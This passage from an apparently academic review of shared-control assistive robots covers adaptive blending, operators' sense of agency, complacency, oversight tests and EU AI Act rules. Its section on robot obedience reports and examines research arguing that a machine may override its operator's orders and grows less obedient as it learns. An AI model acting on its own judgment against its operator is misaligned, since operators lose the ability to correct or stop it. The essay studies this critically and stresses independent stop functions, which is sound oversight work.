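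Adaptation reduced the guidance forces by about a third, whether the initial guidance path followed the middle of the passage or the person's own unassisted route. People found the adaptive guidance less obstructive, but their speed, errors and reported workload did not change significantly. One participant had apparently adapted to guidance along the middle of the passage. The path the program then learned from that person also stayed near the middle, so the program was partly learning a preference that the guidance had created.

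The threshold works for a task that people repeat 20 times. It would not help an operator who steers around a child's hand once, because even a large detour can be a poor predictor of the path she will want later. She would want the arm to follow her correction immediately but not change its later behavior.

A program that learns from blended commands, as *BlenDAgger* does, can also learn the wrong action. In the two-cup example with a weight of 0.5, the operator's full push right and the machine's full command left would add up to zero. A program that stored this sum would learn to stop where she wanted it to go right, and would need further corrections before it learned to do so. The bottle program of Nikolaidis and colleagues could learn even less, because its disagreement penalty could make the robot yield but did not change its ranking of the bottles.

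### The argument for disobedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that, in principle, a machine should not always accept an override. In their example, a self-driving car should let its owner take the wheel when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child accidentally switch it to manual mode.

In their model, a person gives the robot an order at each step, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as how far away a cup is or how full. The person knows the weights. The robot doesn't, but it can learn about them from her orders, because the model assumes, as the standard algorithm does, that she usually chooses what is best for her but sometimes makes mistakes. Two quantities describe the robot. Its obedience is the probability that it carries out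 the order. Its autonomy advantage is the extra value it produces, on average, compared with a robot that always obeys:

advantage = average of (value of the robot's action − value of the order)

A robot must sometimes disobey to do better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that has a correct model and chooses the best action given everything it has learned never does worse on average than an obedient one. The two do equally well only if the person never makes a mistake.

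A robot that disobeys an order can be more likely to give the operator what she prefers. Suppose an operator always prefers the same one of two cups but orders the wrong one 20 per cent of the time. She orders the left cup on Monday and Tuesday and the right cup on Wednesday. Together, the three orders make it four times as likely that she prefers the left cup as the right one. If the robot brings the left cup on Wednesday despite her order, it has an 80 per cent chance of bringing the cup she prefers, compared with 20 per cent if it obeys.

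The conclusion depends on her preference staying the same. If she makes a new choice each day, Monday's and Tuesday's orders are irrelevant, and obeying on Wednesday has the 80 per cent chance of being right. Milli and colleagues assume fixed preference weights. That may suit general tastes, but operators in shared control change goals between tasks and sometimes within one.

The robot in the model also becomes less obedient as it learns. Once it has learned the weights, it follows an order only if that order is the best action. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) had examined whether a machine has reason to let a person switch it off. Milli and colleagues summarize the answer as a trade-off between the machine's uncertainty about what the person wants and the person's rationality. In both models, the machine defers partly because it is unsure. An operator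 who has used an adaptive machine for a year may find it harder to override than when it was new, even if she has more reason to object.

That would be acceptable if the machine's confidence were justified, but it can be confident and wrong if its model leaves out something the operator cares about. Suppose there are three cups, at 10, 20 and 30 centimetres, and distance is the only feature in the robot's model. The operator wants the middle cup because it is the only full one. If the robot infers that she prefers short distances, it will favour the nearest cup, and if it infers that she prefers long ones, the farthest. No weight on distance makes the middle cup better than both of the others, so no number of orders for it will lead the robot to infer that she wants it.

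In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked features were less obedient than they should have been and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. The researchers therefore recommend a model that is too complex over one that is too simple.

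They also recommend a maximum likelihood estimate, which picks the weights that make the person's orders most probable and uses no prior expectations about her. A robot that does this carries out her first order if any set of weights could explain it, and its actions do not depend on an accurate estimate of how often she makes mistakes. The theoretically optimal robot has neither guarantee.

The same property provides a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations. For each order, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that had been her first order. With the right features, it almost always should. If it often wouldn't have, the robot goes on obeying. An order for the middle cup would fail this test. But if all three cups were full during the trial period and she always took the nearest, the robot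 would pass and then disobey her the first time the nearest cup was empty. Repeating the trial from time to time would reduce this risk.

The model also leaves out mutual adaptation. In it, the person gives orders in the same way however the robot responds, a version of the stationarity assumption. An operator who finds that the robot ignores single orders may start repeating or exaggerating them, as some people did with their gaze in the *ASHA* study. The robot would then count each repetition as independent evidence and become overconfident about what the operator wants. Milli and colleagues tested no people, and the orders in their model were separate decisions with no penalty for delay. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

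More recent work also gives the operator the final say in some cases. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) accept in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine may sometimes be right to refuse an order. But they point out that autonomous machines make mistakes, so operators should not always accept a refusal. To override a refusal, the operator needs a control that works regardless of what the program has inferred about her, such as an independent stop function.

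## Whether the operator can still judge the machine

An operator with the authority and time to override the machine still has to notice when she should. She needs to know what the machine did and whether it was right. She also needs to know how much of the result was her own work, so that she can judge how she would manage without the machine.

In the two-cup example, one push left moves the arm left at 0.80 of full speed:

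| What she has to judge | Correct answer | What a mistake leads to |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine did | It added 0.30 of the 0.80 | She blames the joystick for the program's behaviour, or the reverse |
| Whether it was right | Yes, if she wants the left cup | She lets a wrong movement continue, or stops a right one |
| How much was her own work | Her push directly supplied 0.50 of the 0.80 | She misjudges what she could do with the assistance off |

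A person can get one of these right and another wrong. For example, a wheelchair user can see that her chair took a corner well but think that she was controlling it when the planner did most of the steering. Some of the passive users in Xi and Shino's study made this mistake.

### Felt control and preferences

Researchers usually study the last of these judgements through the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action oneself. According to the comparator model, a leading explanation, people compare the result they expected from an action with the result they perceive, and a mismatch weakens this feeling.

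*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) measured this feeling in 24 people who guided a robot arm to a small can with a joystick. The program's command always pointed straight at the can. The blend weight affected only the arm's direction, and the joystick set its speed, so a person could stop the arm by letting go even at a weight of 0, when the program alone chose the direction.

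Each participant made five pairs of grasps without knowing the blend weights. After each pair, the participant said which grasp had more assistance, or that they were equal, and rated the second grasp on four statements, such as that the arm moved "as if it was obeying my will". All four ratings fell as the program's share rose. The statistical tests suggest that they fell mostly in the middle of the range of weights and changed little near either end.

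People could partly detect the program's share when comparing two grasps made one after the other. Most answers were correct when the two weights differed by 0.2 or more, but most people judged a difference of 0.1 to be no difference. On average, they got three pairs out of five right, compared with 1.7 expected from guessing among the three answers. If an adaptive machine raised its share by 0.02 a session, it would take ten sessions to change by 0.2, and the operator could not compare the first and last sessions back to back.

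The arm took longer paths when people felt more in control (a correlation of 0.52). More assistance shortens the path and lowers felt control, so this correlation may only reflect the different blend weights. The analysis also treated 120 grasps as independent, although they came from 24 people. In some heavily assisted grasps, the path was nearly direct and people still rated their control above neutral, so a direct path and a feeling of control do not always conflict.

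The researchers suggest tracking how much control the operator feels during use by measuring the angle between the operator's command and the arm's actual movement. Suppose the operator pushes forward and the program commands an equally strong movement to the right. The angle is 18 degrees when the operator's command has a blend weight of 0.75, 45 degrees at 0.5 and 72 degrees at 0.25. But if both commands point forward, the angle is zero at every weight. An operator who agrees with the program therefore cannot tell from the arm's direction how much the program is contributing.

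In a second experiment, the same people set the program's share with a dial, which they could turn at any time. In 54 per cent of the 192 trials, the average setting was at or near an even split. People chose close to full assistance in 20 per cent and none in 5 per cent. The dial started at the even split, and in two-thirds of trials people did not move it during the task, so the result may not show a preference for sharing control equally. The researchers acknowledge that the starting position may have influenced the result, and that turning a dial while steering may have been too much effort.

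Felt control also depends on who decided how the robot behaves. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, had 21 people imagine using four household robots and rate each on six questions about control, intention and responsibility. Their statistical model gives these ratings out of 5:

| Robot | Who determines its actions | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| User-controlled | The user, by remote control | 3.4 |
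| User-programmed | A program learned from the user's demonstrations | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | The manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| Operated by a third party | A professional, by remote control | 1.4 |

The user-programmed robot and the fully autonomous one both act by themselves, yet they differ by a full point. Yang and colleagues conclude that people can keep much of their sense of agency over an autonomous robot if they program it themselves. But the extra point may instead come from the chance to override the robot. Participants were told that they could take over the user-programmed robot with a controller if they were dissatisfied, while the description of the autonomous robot included no such option.

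Preferences varied with risk. For watering plants and fetching mail, people mostly ranked one of the two autonomous robots first. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching medication, they overwhelmingly chose the robot they controlled themselves. The participants were all between 18 and 34. None of them used the robots, so Yang and colleagues measured expectations of control. If those expectations hold in use, a machine that learns from its operator may feel like her own work even when it acts alone. The survey did not address whether she would know what it had learned.

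### Misjudging the machine's share

Whether an operator has control depends on what would have happened if she had acted differently, and she seldom sees that. If a program always takes the arm to the left cup, whatever the operator does, she will see the arm do what she wants every time she wants the left cup. She may feel fully in control, although she has no control. Some players in the bubble game made the opposite mistake and concluded that the program ignored their keys.

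In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) produced a false impression of this kind. Seventeen students steered a moving dot into a square in one corner of a screen, using the left and right arrow keys to turn it. The dot responded after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the 60 trials, the computer helped by ignoring any command that would turn the dot away while the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the square. The researchers did not mention this help, saying only that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of control.

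| Delay | Commands ignored with assistance | Felt control, compared with no assistance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 32% | No difference |
| 400 ms | 44% | Higher |
| 700 ms | 50% | Higher |

Only one of the 17 participants noticed that the dot often failed to respond to commands while it was heading for the square. At the two longer delays, the others felt more in control because they reached the square faster, even though close to half of their commands had no effect.

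The participants were arguably right, in one sense, that they had more control with assistance, because they wanted to reach the square and did so more reliably. But the assistance worked for only one goal. A participant who had decided to go to a different corner could not have turned the dot away while it was heading roughly towards the first. The ratings rose with task success and did not reflect this limit.

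People can feel more in control after a success even when it depends on luck. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), people steered a dot to a target that changed unpredictably between white and blue. A trial counted as a success only if the target was white when the dot arrived. Successful and failed trials were almost identical until that moment, but people reported more control over the dot after a success.

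These results seem to contradict the grasping study, where assistance improved performance and lowered felt control. Wen and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both. When a device responds promptly, people can compare each command with its effect and notice when the two differ. When the response is slow or confusing, that comparison becomes unreliable, so people judge their control by how well the task is going. This would explain why assistance made no difference to felt control at the shortest delay, although it also made no significant difference to performance there. If this explanation is right, an operator's feeling of control is least informative when the interface is slow or noisy, which is also when she needs the most assistance.

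A person who physically feels the device move should be harder to mislead. Davis, Abbott and Stuart (2025) tested this in *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* with 20 able-bodied people who wore a shoulder harness. Moving the shoulder closed a virtual gripper, and a cable transmitted the grip force back to the wearer. When an object began to slip, the wearer tried to stop it, and in most conditions a program also tightened the grip 0 to 600 milliseconds after the slip began.

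Every version of the assistance lowered the sense of agency compared with no assistance. The loss appeared smallest when the program acted at about 400 or 500 milliseconds, close to people's typical reaction time of 380. Davis and colleagues see this delay as a way to help while preserving agency, but it loses most of the benefit. Immediate assistance shortened the slip by 25 centimetres on average, while assistance after 500 milliseconds shortened it by only 2.5.

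Most people recognized that the program was helping, though a few reported no assistance when it coincided with their own reaction. They were less accurate about whether the help worked. Assistance after 600 milliseconds did not measurably shorten the slip, yet people rated their performance as better than without help. An operator may therefore know that a machine acted but misjudge its effect.

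In 2026, Liang and colleagues tested their system that temporarily takes over one of two robot arms, and their results were closer to those of Wen and colleagues. Ten people worked without assistance, ten with assistance triggered by the geometry of the task, and ten with assistance triggered by signs of frustration or fatigue. The groups rated their overall control at 5.8, 6.5 and 7.4 out of 10, respectively. Their ratings of task mastery rose in the same order, from 6.1 to 8.4, even though the third group completed the least of the hardest task (40 per cent, against 53 per cent without assistance). The ratings covered all three tasks, not only the hardest. The groups were small and the researchers reported no significance tests for the ratings, so the differences are only suggestive.

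The interface in that study announced each intervention with a pop-up message. Participants watched the camera image so closely that they missed the messages, and some had minor conflicts with the arm because they had not realized it was moving by itself. Displaying information about the machine is therefore not enough if the operator has to look away from the task to read it.

### Complacency

Even an operator who understands her share of the work has to keep checking the machine's. Complacency is a decline in checking that comes with a machine's reliability, and it can occur without laziness or blind trust. Suppose checking an action takes the operator one second and catching an error saves 20 seconds of repairs. If the machine makes errors in 10 per cent of its actions, each check saves two seconds on average, which is more time than it takes. If the rate falls to 1 per cent, each check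 saves only 0.2 seconds on average, which is less time than it takes.

The table follows such an operator through 1,000 actions at a time. The figures are invented.

| Period | Errors | Share she catches | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable machine | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| After the machine improves | 10 | 40% | 4 | 6 |
| Conditions change | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |

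The machine's errors fall by nine-tenths, but the errors the operator misses fall only from 10 to 6 per 1,000 actions. Then something changes, such as the lighting in her kitchen or the grip of a worn glove, and the machine makes as many errors as it did at first. The operator now misses 60 per 1,000 because she is still checking at the rate that suited the machine when it was more accurate. That is 0.05 more missed errors per action than in the first period, so 80 actions in the new conditions cancel the four missed errors avoided over the previous 1,000.

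The figure of 60 holds only if she does not respond to the change. She might, because she now catches about four errors in every 100 actions, up from fewer than one. If she returned to catching 90 per cent of errors after the first 100 actions, she would miss 6 errors in those 100 and 9 in the rest, or 15 in all. The danger is greatest when the first few errors are serious, or when they produce no visible sign at the time.

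If a learning machine treats any action the operator doesn't correct as approved, it also uses each error she misses as an example of correct behaviour.

### Drivers over four weeks

Partly automated cars provide some of the best evidence on how attention changes with use. These cars steer within the lane and keep their distance from the car ahead, but the driver must supervise and take over when necessary. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organization, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology filmed drivers in these cars for a month each. The automation did not learn from the drivers, so these studies isolate how the human adapts.

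Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, analysed 29 people who drove a 2017 Volvo S90 between 2016 and 2019 and used its Pilot Assist system whenever they liked. Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during those years, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups by version. The table compares the first two weeks with the last two. Distraction here means handling a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming and similar activities on major highways.

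| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist | Time distracted, driving manually | Time distracted, with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 1.6 → 1.0 | 12% → 17% | 6% → 19% |
| After the first | 2.4 → 0.6 | 13% → 10% | 7% → 25% |
| After both | 18.0 → 7.9 | 15% → 19% | 32% → 34% |

The first two groups were less distracted with the automation than without it at first, but more distracted by the end. One would expect this pattern if people watch a new system carefully and then relax. However, these groups hardly used the system. The second group's 25 per cent comes from about 36 minutes of driving among ten people, or roughly nine minutes of distraction. The first group's rise was not statistically significant on this combined measure, although its rises in eating and grooming and in driving with both hands off the wheel were significant.

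There is much more footage of the third group, and it shows no significant change over the month. Those drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. Unlike the other two groups, they had been recruited because they drove long distances on highways, and their training emphasized the benefits of the system. Either difference could have made them relax sooner. The second update had made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent, but this did not prevent the distraction.

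IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports an earlier analysis of the first group, so it is not separate evidence. After correcting errors in the video coding, the institute found that these drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the start. Hands-free driving remained uncommon despite this large increase. In the 2024 analysis, it rose from 0.5 to 6.2 per cent of the time drivers used Pilot Assist.

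IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a second study, which followed 14 people driving a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot checked attention only by sensing turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected no force for a while, it gave a reminder, then a series of alarms, and finally slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in a little over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. For roughly half of them, the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough.

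From the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26 per cent and the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64 per cent. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the wheel and how to silence the reminder with a nudge. Around the time of the warnings, they looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. Someone who saw only the drop in escalated warnings would conclude that the drivers had become more attentive.

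Both studies measured where people's eyes and hands were. Neither counted how many of the automation's errors the drivers missed, so they support the first step of the complacency argument (less checking) better than the second (more missed errors). Some of the distraction may also have been sensible, if drivers had learned which stretches of road the system handled dependably. But Reagan and colleagues cite several federal investigations of fatal crashes in which inattention during partly automated driving played a major part, which suggests that the distraction was not always sensible.

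### Outdated expectations

An operator who keeps checking the machine concentrates on situations where it has gone wrong before. If the machine then changes, she may be watching for the wrong errors.

Suppose a robot arm sorts 100 objects, 20 of them glass. It handles all the glass ones badly and everything else well, so the operator takes over whenever she sees glass, and together they get all 100 right. An update then teaches the arm to handle glass, but it starts to drop 10 of the metal objects:

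| | Arm alone | Arm and operator, before she relearns |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 100 |
| New version, fails with 10 metal objects | 90 | 90 |
| Alternative version, fails with 10 glass objects | 90 | 100 |

The two updates make the arm equally accurate. The first makes the pair perform worse because the operator still takes over for glass, which the arm can now handle, and still leaves metal to the arm, which no longer handles it well. After the second, she can still trust the arm with every object the old version handled well. Engineers call such an update backward compatible.

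In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues (2019) ran experiments in which people received advice from an AI system and had to learn when to follow it. An update that made the system more accurate but moved its errors to new situations lowered the team's performance below what it would have been with no update. Performance recovered once people had learned the new pattern of errors. A compatible update, which did not introduce errors in new situations, raised the team's performance.

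The participants could consider each piece of advice before accepting it. An operator sharing control of a moving arm has less time, so the period of relearning could do more harm, though the experiments did not test this.

Retraining doesn't produce compatible updates by default. Bansal and colleagues found that training a system on more data improved its accuracy while often changing which cases it got right. Designers can add a penalty for new errors, but the stronger the penalty, the more accuracy they give up. The best compromise differs between operators because each has experience of different cases. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) reports that adjusting the training to individual users improved this trade-off by about 20 per cent on average, and by up to 300 per cent for some users.

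Companies usually announce software updates, but an adaptive machine may change its parameters every session, or every few seconds, without notice. Its operator's expectations may never catch up with its behaviour. However, each change is small, and a machine that learns only from her own use is more likely to keep the behaviour she relies on than one the manufacturer retrains on everybody's data.

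### Errors that people can learn

Experience can also improve an operator's judgement. The experiments with AI advice worked only because people first learned when the system was wrong. In related experiments, Bansal and colleagues found that people learned this more easily when the errors were consistent and few conditions defined them. For example, an operator can easily learn that a robot always fails with glass. It takes longer to learn that it fails with tall glass objects when the light is behind them. If it fails with one glass object in five, the operator can't tell which one to watch.

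The operator also has to see the error. If she lets an arm continue and it drops a glass, she learns immediately that her decision was wrong. She gets no such feedback when a decoder turns a slightly wrong command into a slightly wrong movement. The Tesla drivers learned the timing of the attention reminder so well because it came at a regular interval and had an obvious signal. Drivers who repeatedly met the autonomous car of Sagheb and colleagues also learned to anticipate its manoeuvres. People can evidently learn to predict a machine accurately within weeks or even hours if its behaviour is regular enough.

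Mutual adaptation can remove this advantage, because the operator corrects the errors she recognizes and the machine can learn not to repeat them. In the first period of the complacency example, she caught 90 of the machine's 100 errors in 1,000 actions. If the machine learns never to repeat a kind of error she has corrected, ten errors remain in every 1,000 actions, and its error rate falls from 10 per cent to 1. If she missed those ten through brief lapses of attention, she will catch most of them next time. But if she could not recognize them, she will keep missing all ten, and the share of errors she catches will fall from 90 per cent to zero even though her attention has not declined.

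## Tests, design measures and rules that protect human control

An operator's oversight of a robot can decline even while ordinary performance measures improve. To detect this, a tester has to switch off the robot's assistance, make the robot err, or change the operator's goal, and then record what the operator does.

### Tests for a loss of oversight

An assistance-off test measures what the operator can do alone. The first attempt is the most informative, because it shows what would happen if the assistance failed without warning. In the gripper example, the operator would stop 8 centimetres short on that attempt. If she relearned at a rate of 0.1, she would be 3.1 centimetres short on the tenth, so an average over the session would understate the danger. The tester also needs her results from before she used the assistance, to distinguish skill she lost from skill she never had.

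The test takes time and tires users, and the machine has to stop learning during it. It is unsafe in traffic or when the arm is carrying something hot. If a user cannot move the device unaided, the tester learns nothing new by switching off all assistance. The tester can instead lower the machine's share of control in steps to find the smallest share the user needs to do the task. If that share rises over several months, either the user has become more dependent on the machine or their condition has worsened.

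In a planted-error test, the tester makes the robot arm do something wrong, such as reach for the wrong cup, and records whether the operator notices and how quickly she responds. The test must also include correct movements, because otherwise an operator who stopped the arm every time would appear to notice every error.

A test needs many planted errors to give a firm estimate of how often an operator misses them. An operator who catches all 30 planted errors could still have a long-run miss rate of nearly 10 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). But planting errors too often changes the operator behaviour being tested. In the complacency example, checking saves time only if the machine errs in more than 5 per cent of its actions. If its own error rate is 1 per cent and the tester adds an error to every tenth action, the total rises to about 11 per cent, which gives the operator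 good reason to start checking again. Planting one error in every 50 actions keeps the total near 3 per cent, but the tester then needs 1,500 actions to plant 30 errors.

Operators should agree to such a test beforehand without knowing when the errors will come. Letting the robot complete a planted error is unsafe near people or on a road. The arm could instead move slowly and stop before it touches the wrong cup. The tester could also use a simulator, though people may be less careful there because they have less to lose.

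A timed reversal test measures how quickly an operator can redirect the robot once she knows she must. Partway through a movement, the tester signals her to switch to the other cup. In the two-cup model with equal blend weights, an operator who has pushed left n times must push right n times before the arm moves right at half speed. The robot should therefore cause a delay of two pushes if the signal comes after two pushes, and ten if it comes after ten. If the measured delays are four and twelve pushes, the operator accounts for the extra two in each case.

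Belsare and colleagues used two measures that suit this test: the share of time for which the inferred goal matched the person's real one, and the number of times the inferred goal changed. Their tasks had no unexpected reversals, so fewer changes meant steadier inference. After a reversal, a program that never changed its estimate would get the best possible score on the second measure even though the arm went to the wrong cup, so the delay is a better measure here. Testing with reversals takes only a few minutes, but the tester has to know the goals, and reversals are unsafe at full speed near obstacles. The test also doesn't show whether the operator would notice a wrong goal without a signal.

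All these results apply only to the version of the machine that was tested and to the operator's state on that day. Repeating the tests after each update would keep the results current, but this is impractical for a machine like the armband decoder of Campbell and colleagues, which changed every ten seconds. A quicker check is to replay a fixed set of recorded inputs through the current version and the last version she was tested with, and count how often their commands differ. Comparing each version only with the one before it would miss slow change, such as a blend weight that moves by 0.02 a session.

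The operator repeats the tests when the difference passes a set limit. She should also repeat them at regular intervals, even if the machine has not changed, because people's habits change, as they did in the month-long studies of drivers. However, with repetition she may get better at the tests without getting better at supervising the machine in daily use.

### Controlling how the machine changes

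Designers can slow the machine's learning to give the operator time to keep up, but slower learning is not always safer. In De Santis's 2021 simulations, the interface did badly when it learned slowly and the user learned fast, or the reverse. A designer seldom knows how fast a particular operator learns.

Scheduled learning keeps the machine fixed during a session and installs changes between sessions. This gives the operator a stable device to learn and testers a definite version to test, but the machine can't respond to sudden changes in the signal. When the armband slipped in the 2024 experiment by Campbell and colleagues, accuracy without updating was 48 per cent. If the decoder weren't updated until the next morning, the wearer would have that accuracy for the rest of the day. A compromise would be to correct drift immediately but delay changes to the blend weight, the list of goals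 and the learned movements until the session ends.

*Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator* (Falcone, 2026) uses a short version of this idea. The controller updates its estimate of the operator's state every second but can change the device's settings at most once every five seconds. Falcone tested it only on simulated operators.

If an update goes wrong, the operator can go back to a saved version. That version can remain usable for a long time, as it did for the Cybathlon pilot, who could still drive with his old decoder after a year's break. But a rollback changes only the machine, so the operator may need to adjust to it again. In the gripper example, she ends up supplying 2 centimetres of the correction and the machine 8. If she went back to the version saved after the first attempt, which supplied 4, the arm would stop 4 centimetres short. That is only 1 centimetre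 better than when that version was new, because she has learned to supply just 1 more centimetre since then. The operator or her clinician should therefore be able to start a rollback without waiting for the manufacturer, and it should include a short period of practice.

### Showing the inferred goal and its uncertainty

Belsare and colleagues provide the best evidence on displays. Their participants used a robot arm to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling from a cluttered table. The assistance program stayed the same, and only the feedback differed. In some conditions, a screen showed either a box around the inferred goal or boxes and confidence scores for all the candidate goals. In others, a voice gave similar information.

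All four kinds of feedback improved the match between the inferred and actual goals, with no significant difference between them, so confidence scores added nothing measurable to simply naming the goal. The effect on trust was much less consistent. Only the single box raised it significantly, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7, and only in the sorting task. People's preferences also depended on the task:

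| Preferred condition | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the inferred goal | 24% | 48% |
| Boxes and confidence scores for all candidates | 52% | 16% |
| Voice naming the inferred goal | 12% | 16% |
| Voice giving confidence scores | 0% | 8% |
| Assistance without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| No assistance | 4% | 8% |

Because the inference program did not change, the better match must have come from the way people steered. They could see or hear which object the program had selected and adjust their inputs until it selected the right one. A display therefore changes the data that a learning machine collects, and a designer who adds one may need to retrain the program on data from people who can see it. The sessions lasted about 75 minutes, so the study does not show whether people would still look at the display after months of correct guesses.

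Some systems convey the goal without a screen. *Legible Shared Autonomy* uses the path of the robot's arm, while *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* uses the way the robot responds to the operator. In the second study, 10 of 12 participants preferred this method to ordinary assistance or no assistance. The benefit was clearest when goals changed partway through a task.

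A display of uncertainty is useful only if the uncertainty is accurate. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Teleoperation*, worked on this problem for a program that turns a two-dimensional joystick input into velocities for seven joints. The program predicts the movement the operator intends, along with a range around it. A calibration method then widens or narrows the range so that it contains the intended movement about 90 per cent of the time. At each step it updates a number a, with smaller values giving wider ranges:

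a ← a + 0.005 × (0.1 − miss)

"Miss" is 1 if the intended movement fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. A miss lowers *a* by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, so over time about one movement in ten falls outside the range. The table shows how often the range contained the intended movement.

| Task | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
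| Grasping a cup | 52.7% | 92.6% |
| Reaching along direct paths | 82.1% | 91.9% |
| Reaching along indirect paths, unlike the training data | 68.8% | 90.2% |

A method can achieve high coverage just by giving very wide ranges. In another cup-grasping test, a rival method based on five neural networks covered every intended movement, but its ranges were about 17 times as wide. Calibration also takes time. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, the miss rate can differ from the 10 per cent target by at most 181 divided by the number of steps, so guaranteeing a rate within five percentage points of the target takes 3,620 steps.

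The method suits mutual adaptation because it does not assume that the operator's behaviour stays the same. But it works only if the intended movement is known. Zhao and colleagues knew it because they replayed recorded demonstrations, some of which the researchers had performed themselves. In ordinary use, the program would have the same labelling problem as an adaptive decoder. Misses could also cluster at the moment of grasping even if the average is 90 per cent. The researchers did not test whether warning an operator of high uncertainty would help the operator intervene.

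*SPIRIT* (2026), a system for handling objects with a flying robot, has a screen that shows the operator the program's uncertainty and the current level of authority. She can change that level with a foot pedal, which lets her take back control without relying on the program's estimate of what she wants.

### Reserving authority and skill for the operator

A minimum blend weight for the operator's input guarantees the operator some direct control, however confident the machine is. Genua and colleagues' system instead moves to full autonomy when it is certain of the goal.

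The right floor depends on how hard the operator can push. Suppose her strongest push is a fraction p of full strength and the machine opposes it with a full-strength command. She can reverse the arm only if:

w × p > 1 − w, which means w > 1 / (1 + p)

To override an opposing full-strength command from the robot, an operator who can push at full strength needs a weight above 0.5. If her strongest push is 0.4, she needs a weight above 0.71. An operator with weaker input therefore needs a higher minimum weight, which leaves her with less help. A designer could instead reduce the robot's share only when the two commands conflict, but then a tremor or a slip would remove the help when she needed it. There is little direct evidence for any particular minimum. People nearly always succeeded at a weight of 0.8 in Aronson and Short's cup experiment, but the researchers had also halved the robot's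 speed.

Falcone's controller sets a minimum strength for the device's feedback to the operator. In simulation, a version without this minimum, designed only to reduce signs of mismatch between expectation and feedback, withheld the feedback, because an operator who receives none cannot be surprised by it. That version also lacked the preferences for task success and for signs that the operator experienced the device as part of her body, so the comparison does not show how much the minimum contributes alone.

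Regular unassisted practice could keep the operator ready to take over, but the evidence is indirect. None of the longer studies compared people who regularly practised without assistance with people who didn't. Fitzsimons and colleagues found in 2019 that training in which people made every movement themselves produced skill that lasted at least a week. The Cybathlon pilot kept his skill through a year without competing, which suggests that some well-learned skills may not need frequent practice.

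Regular practice without assistance could do more harm than good for people who depend on the machine. In Tonin and colleagues' simulated wheelchair drives, the second participant reached fewer than half as many waypoints without assistance as with it. A weekly drive without help would reduce that person's mobility for an uncertain benefit. It would be safer to practise with slightly less help in an open space, or to practise only the skills that oversight requires, such as stopping the chair and changing its destination.

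A stop function should not learn. If the program interprets a stop command in the light of past behaviour, it may eventually treat the command as a mistake. The signal should also reach the motors by a separate route, which is difficult to arrange for someone who controls a device through a decoder. In the 2016 final, the first Cybathlon pilot's decoder could no longer detect his imagined hand movements, so a stop command based on them would have failed. A switch worked by the breath, chin or cheek would avoid this problem for people who can use one. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example if a wheelchair is halfway across a road or a prosthetic hand is supporting someone's weight, so designers have to decide what a safe stop is for each device.

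### Official rules

None of the main official texts on these devices requires a manufacturer to test operator and machine together after both have changed, though some come closer to requiring it than others.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires manufacturers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it safely. This covers most of what an operator needs, but the article does not require anyone to test whether a particular operator can still do these things after a year. If a system continues to learn, Article 15 requires its designers to reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into later inputs. Under Article 43, a change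 does not require a new assessment if the manufacturer specified it before the first one.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and gave manufacturers more time to meet the Act's high-risk obligations. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products under the laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists the same dates. Section A includes the EU's medical device law, which can cover prostheses and powered wheelchairs.

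The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component, which is one way an AI system in a product becomes high-risk. Its recitals, which explain the law, exclude systems intended solely for "user assistance", convenience or automation. A program intended to prevent collisions would count as a safety component, but one that only helps an operator reach a cup could avoid that classification, and therefore Article 14, even if using it gradually weakens her ability to take over.

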